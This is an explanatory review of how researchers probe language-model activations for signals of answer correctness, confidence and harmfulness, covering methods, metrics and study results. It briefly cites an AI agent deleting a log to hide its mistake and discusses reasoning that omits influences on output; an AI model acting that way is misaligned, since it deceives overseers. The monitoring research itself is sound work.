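# Internal self-evaluation signals in language models: how they are found and whether they can be trusted

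## What is an internal self-evaluation signal, and how is one found?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers that its users never see. An internal self-evaluation signal is a pattern in these numbers that carries information about the quality, likely success or harmfulness of what the model is doing. For example, a signal can indicate whether the answer the model has just given is right, how confident the model is, or whether a request or an action is harmful.

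Researchers look for such signals because models write false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, which makes the text alone a poor guide to accuracy. If a model's internal activations differ in some regular way between true and false statements, someone could use them to catch errors that a reader of the text would miss. The basic technique, training small classifiers on a network's activations, predates this use. Researchers in language processing have used it since about 2015, at first mainly to learn whether networks encoded grammar, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

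### From tokens to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

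new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

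The lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text are called activations, or hidden states. OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, so a 20-token sentence produces about 2.6 million numbers. Anyone who has the model's weights can run it and copy any of these numbers without affecting the computation, for example the 4,096 numbers at layer 20 for the last token of an answer.

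The choice of token and layer to read matters. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of an answer can hold information about the question and the whole answer, while the vector at the last token of the question can hold only a forecast of the answer. Early layers deal largely with wording and the last layers with choosing the next token, which is a reason to read a layer in between. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried several depths in five small models and got the best results between 56% and 70% of the way through the layers.

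### Two ways to find a signal

The commonest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property. Suppose the property is "this answer is correct". The researcher gives the model a few hundred questions, marks its answers against a key, and saves one activation vector h for each answer. A logistic-regression probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a single number called the offset. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, so p can be used as a probability. For example, if h has only two numbers, (2, −1), and w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model itself, until p is high for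 the correct answers and low for the wrong ones.

The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, meaning a vector along which some property increases. Here the property is the probe's score, which rises as h moves along w. A simpler way to get a direction, which needs no training, is to subtract the average activation over wrong answers from the average over correct answers. The score of a new answer is then the dot product d·h, where d is this difference of means.

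Armstrong and colleagues did this with fifty questions. For each question, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one, then averaged the fifty differences. A logistic regression fitted to the same fifty examples came within 2.1 percentage points of the same accuracy. The choice of comparison set mattered far more. When they subtracted the activation for an empty answer instead of those for wrong answers, the resulting direction was very consistent but useless for identifying right answers, because it mostly encoded the presence of any answer. With Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the empty-answer direction picked the right option on 27.6% of a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with 66.5% for the direction built from wrong answers. Subtraction and logistic regression both return a direction for whatever separates the two sets of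 examples. If the sets differ in length, topic or phrasing as well as in correctness, the direction may capture one of those differences instead.

### Testing on questions the probe has not seen

A probe on 4,096 numbers has so many weights that it can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't show that the probe has found a signal, so the researcher has to score it on questions left out of training.

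Belinkov describes a further check, from Hewitt and Liang, that trains a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtracts its performance from the real probe's. A large difference suggests that the real probe found information in the activations, and a small one suggests that it had the capacity to memorise its labels. Linear probes tend to do well on this check and more complex probes badly, which is one reason much of the field uses the formula above.

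Test data can easily leak into training. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper on the same model had built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random, so near-copies of the test items ended up in the training set and inflated the results. Splitting by question avoids this by keeping all answers to one question in the same set. Choosing a layer also requires separate data, because a researcher who tries seven layers on the test set and reports the best has used the test set as part of training. A stricter test holds out a whole topic or task.

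The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection.) It is easy to work out by hand on a small example. Say a probe gives two correct answers the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one:

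- 0.9 against 0.7: right order
- 0.9 against 0.2: right order
- 0.6 against 0.7: wrong order
- 0.6 against 0.2: right order

Three of four pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four leaves it at 0.75, even though the probabilities now mean something different. Probabilities can be taken at face value only if they are calibrated, meaning that confidence matches actual success. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. One standard measure of calibration sorts predictions into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps. A probe can do perfectly on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. If it assigns 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every wrong one, its AUROC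 is 1, but its probabilities are far from the actual success rates of 100% and 0%. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every answer is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the answers are right, but its scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Acting on the scores also requires a threshold. If a detector flags every answer that scores below 0.65 in the example above, it catches the wrong answer at 0.2, misses the one at 0.7, and wrongly flags the correct answer at 0.6. Its false positive rate, the share of correct answers it flags, is one in two. When nearly all of a system's answers are correct, this rate determines the number of false alarms, and it can be high even if the detector has a good AUROC.

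### Correctness, confidence and harmfulness

The labels decide what a probe is about, and the literature uses three kinds of label which it is best to keep apart.

A correctness label comes from an answer key, a calculation or a test suite, regardless of what the model believes. Confidence is the model's estimate that its answer is correct, so its label has to come from something the model does, such as the number it gives when asked or its readiness to stand by the answer. When a model is sure of a wrong answer, the two labels differ, and a probe trained on one should disagree with a probe trained on the other. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, also distinguish confidence from uncertainty. They use "uncertainty" for how spread out the model's predictions are, which has no right answer to check against, and "confidence" for the belief that one particular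 prediction is right.

Labelling something as harmful requires a human judgement or a written policy. The label can apply to a request, such as one for instructions to make a poison, or to the model's own act, such as deleting a log to hide a mistake while working as an agent. A harmless request can lead to a harmful act. Harmfulness is also distinct from correctness, since accurate instructions for making a poison are still harmful.

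### What the model computes, what it says and how probable its words are

Two other methods estimate a model's confidence without examining its internals. Verbal confidence is the words or number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the tokens it produced. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.4, and its natural logarithm is about −0.92.

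Token log-probability measures how expected the wording was, which is only loosely related to truth. Long sentences and rare words lower it, and equivalent answers such as "10 cents" and "$0.10" split the probability between them. A model also writes one word at a time and can't revise earlier words. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is likely enough given the ones before, but almost every natural way to finish the sentence is false. GPT-4 at the time finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet. Information about the error may appear in the activations only after the model has produced the words.

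Verbal confidence may not track correctness closely either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the confidence models stated was a better predictor of whether they would later stand by an answer than of whether the answer was right.

All three measures come from the same computation, and Liang and colleagues order them by how much information they can retain. The token probabilities are a function of the hidden state, so they cannot contain information that the hidden state lacks. The meaning of the text is a coarser summary still, and information can be lost at each step. This is the basic argument for reading activations, but it shows only that they could contain information the other two measures lack. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given probe can extract it.

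### The first experiments, 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models at the AI company Anthropic could judge their own answers. Their simplest method used only the model's output. They asked the model a question, showed it its own answer with the choice "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Larger models judged their answers better, and their probabilities were reasonably well calibrated once the prompt included some worked examples.

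A second method trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained both to predict these labels. Because this training changed the whole model, the extra output was not a probe in the sense used above. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on a story-completion task. The result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction could have been read from the model before this training.

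Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, left the model alone and did without labels too. Their worry was that people might one day be unable to tell whether a model's output was true, in which case nobody could supply the labels. So they relied on logic. Take a yes-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Whatever the truth, exactly one of the two texts is right. Their probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

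[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. Since 0.5 and 0.5 also meet that condition, the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe could not simply find the direction that separates the two words.

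Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method was 71.2% accurate, a modest gain over the 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so for the evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored higher. The result with misleading prompts was more striking. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones while the model's output got worse.

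Azaria and Mitchell used labels again, with a harder held-out test. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. As a control, they trained the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and got about 54%, so the wording of the sentences, as BERT encodes it, doesn't explain the higher accuracy. Their title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", claims more than this experiment shows, because the sentences in the main test came from tables of facts and not from the model. Later work asked whether information about truth amounts to anything like belief.

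### Decoding a property, using it, and making an assessment

A probe that passes its held-out test is evidence that a property can be decoded from the activations. Papers often also claim that the model *uses* this information, or that the information is the model's *own assessment*. These claims are stronger and need other evidence.

Decodability depends partly on the probe. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that nothing in the procedure checks whether the model uses what the probe finds. In earlier work, he and two co-authors trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so knowing it could not help with the task, yet probes could still detect it. Decodability also comes in degrees. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a signal weakly decodable if a probe finds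 it in data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works when someone changes the inputs on which the property depends. Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as flagging doubtful answers, where any score that ranks the answers well is useful whether or not the model uses it.

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. If d is a confidence direction, a positive α should raise the confidence the model states and a negative one should lower it. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on Google's Gemma 3 27B. For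 patching, the researchers first replaced the tokens of the model's answer with averages, which reduced its stated confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. This brought back much of the confidence at some positions but almost none at a neighbouring one. The reverse test, replacing one position with an average in an otherwise normal run, shows whether the model needs the information there.

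Even an accurate probe can pick up information quite different from what the model acts on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, using a second network trained to split the model's activations into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

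Interventions can also mislead. A strong enough push in almost any direction will change a model's behavior, so careful studies compare the results with those from random directions and check that the output still makes sense. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the push may have been too weak. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a check meant to confirm that the steering setup worked changed the answer in none of 400 items, so the paper draws no causal conclusion. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for reading and steering the same direction together, since a direction can be perfectly readable and have no effect on the output.

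A signal that passes all of these tests may still not be an assessment. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a network represents something: its activity must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the activity must be capable of being wrong. The last requirement is disputed, and the 2025 paper drops it, but it fits the ordinary idea of an assessment, which can be mistaken and then lead to mistaken behaviour.

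A more practical difficulty for self-evaluation is that a probe may only be detecting hard questions. Such a probe will predict errors, because hard questions produce more wrong answers. Even if the model used this signal, for example by hedging more when a question looks hard, the signal would contain nothing about how this model did on this answer. Evidence of privileged knowledge would count against this explanation. Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that cannot be recovered from another model reading the same question. Kadavath and colleagues, who raised the problem in a 2022 footnote, made a first attempt at testing for such knowledge with two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

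## Can a probe tell whether a model's answer is correct?

A probe can usually tell whether an answer is correct, but it is far from perfect. On questions similar to its training questions, a good probe scores a right answer above a wrong one about 70% to 90% of the time. Whether that is impressive depends on how well simpler methods predict errors. These include asking the model how sure it is, looking at the probabilities of the tokens it produced, and training a classifier on the text of the question alone. It also matters whether the probe reads the activations before the answer, during the reasoning or after the answer.

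### Before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions, saved the activations at the last token of each question, and then let the model answer. Their direction was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong. About 160 questions were enough to find a direction that gave solid results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

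They compared the direction with two baselines. The first was the model's own confidence, which they asked it to state as a percentage. The second, which they call an assessor, is a classifier that has no access to the model's activations. It takes a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and learns to predict which questions the tested model tends to get right. If a probe can't beat an assessor, it may be using only information that is available from the question's wording.

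On new trivia questions, the assessor outperformed the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.852, against 0.804 for the probe. The probe did better when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested both on other subjects without retraining. On questions asking which country a city is in, the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.88, depending on the model, and the assessor between 0.66 and 0.71. The probe also beat both baselines on the birth years of notable people. So the activations held some information about the model's chances of answering correctly that carried over to new subjects, while the assessor's text features carried over less well.

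In mathematics, the trivia direction predicted success on simple sums well, at 0.78 to 0.86, although the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence did better, at 0.913. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, the direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60, and neither baseline did much better. The trivia direction seems to be the wrong one for word problems, since activations can carry information about success in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics questions and reached 0.84 for a small mathematics model, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used word frequencies.

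Forecasts made from the question alone are limited when the model will do most of its work afterwards. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small non-linear network still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

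The extreme scores in the trivia experiment suggest that the direction reflects confidence more than correctness. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored towards the low end, below questions they tried and got wrong. Some of the highest-scoring wrong answers were near misses about famous people, such as 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

Code is convenient for this kind of experiment because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, which solved about 40% of them on the first attempt. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.881. A baseline classifier given only the length of the prompt reached 0.657, so length partly predicts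 success, and the probe may have been partly measuring length.

To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco took each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation vector separately and fitted a straight line that predicts it from the number of tokens in the prompt. The probe then received only what the line failed to predict:

remainder = activation − (a + b × prompt length)

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.001 for one of the numbers. For a 500-token prompt the line predicts 0.7, so if the actual value is 1.1, the probe gets the difference, 0.4. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks only, applied them to the test tasks, and repeated this on 50 random splits. The AUROC dropped from 0.881 to 0.842, so prompt length explains little of the probe's success. Three more flexible classifiers did no better than the original baseline when given length alone.

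This procedure removes only the linear effect of a single property. The activations still reflect a task's topic, vocabulary and difficulty, and vocabulary at least seems to matter. On tasks from the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues scored up to 0.86 using word frequencies, compared with 0.91 for their best probe. They used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable with Di Cicco's, but prompt length was probably too easy a baseline to beat.

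### During reasoning

Reasoning models often write out a provisional answer, express doubt about it and try another approach before giving a final answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could tell if these provisional answers were correct. They used six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and split each model's reasoning wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. They then used a separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the provisional answer in each piece and compare it with the correct one. The probe was a small neural network whose input was the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the last token of each piece. In many cases the best version of the network was a plain linear probe.

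With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Across the six models and four datasets, the probes' probabilities were usually close to actual success rates, with an average calibration error of 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 cases. Calibration was worst when probes were tested on harder problems than they were trained on. Probes trained on easier mathematics had errors of 0.25 and 0.28 on AIME, a difficult American competition, although they still ranked answers fairly well. The probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, close to chance.

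Another experiment tested a probe on activations from before the model had reached its provisional answer. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% at the halfway point, and peaked at 79% at the end. Most of the gain came at the very beginning and end.

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores only with chance, so it is unclear how much a careful reader could have told from the written reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a harder baseline, a classifier trained on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. On difficult mathematics problems, the classifier scored 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. The researchers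 had decided before the experiment that a lead of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe was using information in the hidden states. The probe's lead was smaller than that, although adding its score to the text features did improve the prediction.

They also looked at which errors the probe missed. To find where an attempt had gone wrong, they restarted the model from many points along its reasoning and checked whether it could still reach the right answer. Some failed attempts stayed recoverable to the end, while others became unrecoverable after a single step. With the larger model and a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classified 47% of the recoverable failures as correct, and 81% of the failures caused by a single step. It also classified as correct about four in five wrong attempts at problems that the model had almost no chance of solving from the start. A probe with an AUROC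 of 0.81 can therefore miss most errors at a natural-looking threshold, especially when most attempts are correct.

It is hard to ensure that a probe reads activations from before the model states its answer. Kirin originally cut the text at the line where the model announces its final answer, but a later check of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe on such text may only be checking an answer already given. Kirin therefore ran a new test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe reached 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. But a language model trained to make the same prediction from those 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the information was also in the text.

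The main practical use for these probes has been to stop the model once it has a good answer. Zhang and colleagues ended the reasoning as soon as the probe gave a provisional answer a probability of being correct above a chosen threshold. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model normally got 88.6% right. With a threshold of 0.85, it got 88.2% right and produced 24% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, it produced 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of provisional answers was less accurate than using the probe, with 82.5% right compared with 87.4% for roughly the same number of tokens.

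Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information to stop. Such savings don't require a correctness signal, though, because if a model has already settled on an answer and won't change it, cutting the remaining text doesn't affect accuracy, even when the answer is wrong. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the probe detected when the model had settled on an answer, right or wrong. Stopping there kept 98% of the full accuracy on 500 MATH problems and saved 26% of the tokens, whereas stopping at a fixed fraction of the reasoning reduced accuracy from 80% to 57%. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe that predicts which multiple-choice option is right, and stopped when the probe's confidence in one option reached 95%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this kept 97% of the performance and saved 68% of the tokens.

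### After the answer

A probe can read any token of a completed answer, and researchers had mostly used the last one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the part that makes an answer right or wrong is often in the middle. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, only "Hartford" matters. They called such tokens the exact answer tokens and used another language model to find them.

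They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The table gives the AUROCs for one of them, Mistral-7b-instruct, on trivia, on sentences that test for gender bias in resolving pronouns (Winobias), and on mathematics. The first two rows are baselines. One is the lowest score the model gave to any token of the exact answer, and the other comes from asking the model whether its answer is true.

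| Method | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token produced | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe did worse on trivia than the lowest token score when applied at the last token, but it beat every baseline when applied at the exact answer. Its advantage varies between models. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, the probe reached 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the lowest token score.

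Orgad and colleagues also measured the signal throughout the response. It is strong right after the question, weakens while the model writes its introductory words, peaks at the exact answer and rises again towards the end. A probe on the token just after the answer does about as well as one on the answer itself. The early and late peaks may have different origins. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested this in 12 models by blocking information from the question's key tokens and checking how the probe's predictions changed. The signal depended on the question in some cases and came from the generated answer itself in others.

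A probe is much more useful if it works on tasks it was not trained for. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, and most AUROCs were above 0.5, partly because they counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as if it had ranked them correctly. When they subtracted the AUROCs of token scores, which need no training, most of the advantage disappeared. The probes kept a lead mainly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts in two trivia sets or using common sense in two sets of ambiguous sentences. The researchers take this to mean that models have several separate mechanisms for separate kinds of truth, rather than one general truthfulness signal.

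Armstrong and colleagues found a geometric counterpart to this result by computing one direction each for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In five models, the similarity between these directions was never much above 0.3 and mostly below 0.17. Directions estimated from only fifty questions are noisy, and noise alone lowers the similarity, so tests of whether a direction works on other datasets are stronger evidence. With the direction from science questions, two of three small models chose the right option on biology questions about 20 percentage points more often than with the standard method. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural ending for a passage, the same direction lowered all three models'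 accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

How well a probe works on new datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained and tested correctness probes across three question sets, and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome. Probes for a Llama model beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on, and still beat it by 15.2 points on the others. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline, on average, on datasets they weren't trained on.

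### Choosing among candidate answers

Researchers can also use a correctness score to pick the best of several answers. When a model takes a multiple-choice test without writing anything, the usual method is to choose the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Armstrong and colleagues used this method as their baseline. On difficult science questions, their direction raised accuracy from 35% to 45% for the weakest of the five models and from 48% to 80% for the strongest. The gains on TruthfulQA were larger, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 28.7% to 80.4%.

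The comparison somewhat overstates the direction's advantage, because the direction uses fifty labelled examples from the same test and the baseline uses none. When Armstrong and colleagues applied the science direction to TruthfulQA, the gain for the three smallest models shrank from about 40 points to between 5 and 13. They say the TruthfulQA direction separates careful answers from overconfident ones. This works well for finding the true option on a test full of popular misconceptions, but elsewhere a confident answer is often right.

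The method also failed on answers the model had written freely. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, then used the science direction to choose one. These choices were right 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the change of format, since they had found the direction using short, tidy options and the free answers were sentences of varying length.

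Orgad and colleagues succeeded at a similar task with a probe trained on the exact answer tokens of the same kind of question. They sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral-7b-instruct and chose the one the probe scored highest. This beat the model's most likely answer, a random choice and a majority vote on all three tasks they tried. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer or usually gave a wrong one. The overall gain was much smaller, and the probe added little where the model was already mostly right.

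Picking the correct program from several seems to be harder. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found that correctness predictors carried over from one programming benchmark to another largely by detecting problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors were of limited use for ranking several solutions to the same problem. The researchers also had each model judge whether a program was correct and tried to predict whether that verdict was right, using the probability the model gave to its own verdict as a baseline. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict beat this baseline by 0.11, and by 0.09 when they switched programming languages. For GPT-OSS-20B, no method stood out.

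### The gap between activations and output

If a probe can pick out the right answer when the model usually writes a wrong one, the activations contain information that the output doesn't reflect. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured this gap for factual questions in three models. It compared how well a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones with rankings based on the model's token probabilities and on its own judgement of whether an answer was true. The probe ranked answers better in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its average advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was better at judging answers when asked. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on how the model is questioned.

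A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated probabilities even when it is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities stated by an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis had trained to predict news events from a set of articles. The two were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. But the probe's average calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the model gave a forecast a 93% probability, it was right 70% of the time, and when it gave 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

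This kind of overconfidence can be corrected without activations, by adjusting the model's stated confidence to fit past results. Sarfati and colleagues compared this correction with a probe on competition mathematics, using a model trained to report its confidence accurately. The adjusted numbers were slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an error of 0.125 against 0.143. The probe was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, the model's token probabilities. The probe was also clearly better than stated confidence at ranking the forecasts of another model, GLM-4.5-Air, scoring 0.783 against 0.691. The same method can therefore draw extra information from one model's activations and only produce better-scaled numbers for another.

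The forecasting model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide than its stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt and reran the model. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt. The probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these 107 cases. The experiment shows that the written reasoning left out an influence on the forecast. Nothing indicates that the model was hiding it, so the result is narrower than their term for the probe, "lie detector", suggests.

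Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, looked for a similar gap in code review. The models judged code that other people had written, so the signal concerns the quality of the code they read, not their own work. Wiryadi trained the probe on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, covering four types of weakness. The test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing a single function, and measured how often the probe gave the flawed version a higher risk score than the repaired one.

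The probe ranked 61% to 67% of pairs correctly, depending on which of five models supplied the activations, compared with 50% for guessing. The more demanding baseline was to ask the same model whether the code was vulnerable and compare its probabilities of "yes" and "no". Without examples in the prompt, this ranked 34% to 50% of pairs correctly. Letting the model reason first raised the range to 45% to 58%, and the probe's lead over this version was statistically significant for only one of the five models. A repair often adds a check to the code, so the probe may have responded partly to length or to familiar-looking safeguards. A comparison with prompting can't rule this out.

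The models wrote the same word for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs, so their written verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The probabilities behind those verdicts still differed slightly. Part of what looks like hidden knowledge in this experiment is therefore information lost when the model turns a probability into a single word.

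## Does the probe read the model's self-knowledge or the question's difficulty?

A correctness probe may only be detecting how hard a question is, and that alone can produce a high score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A probe that outputs only "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of 0.81 (counting ties as half), as good as many of the correctness probes described so far.

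A probe trained to predict correctness can draw on a strong difficulty signal in the model's activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict how hard people find a mathematics problem and, separately, how often the model would solve it. The rank correlation between predicted and true values, which is 1 if their orders match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its best probe reached 0.88 on competition problems rated for difficulty by humans, compared with 0.58 on school word problems with ratings based on language models' attempts to solve them. The model-based ratings are noisy, which may explain part of the difference.

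### What the question alone gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three features of popular datasets that let a classifier predict errors from the question:

- Some answer keys are incomplete. A key may accept only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, which makes "mathematics" count as an error, and a probe can learn which questions have this flaw.
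- Models do better in some domains than in others, so recognising a history question may be enough to predict a wrong answer.
- A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, but a guess on an open question is almost always wrong.

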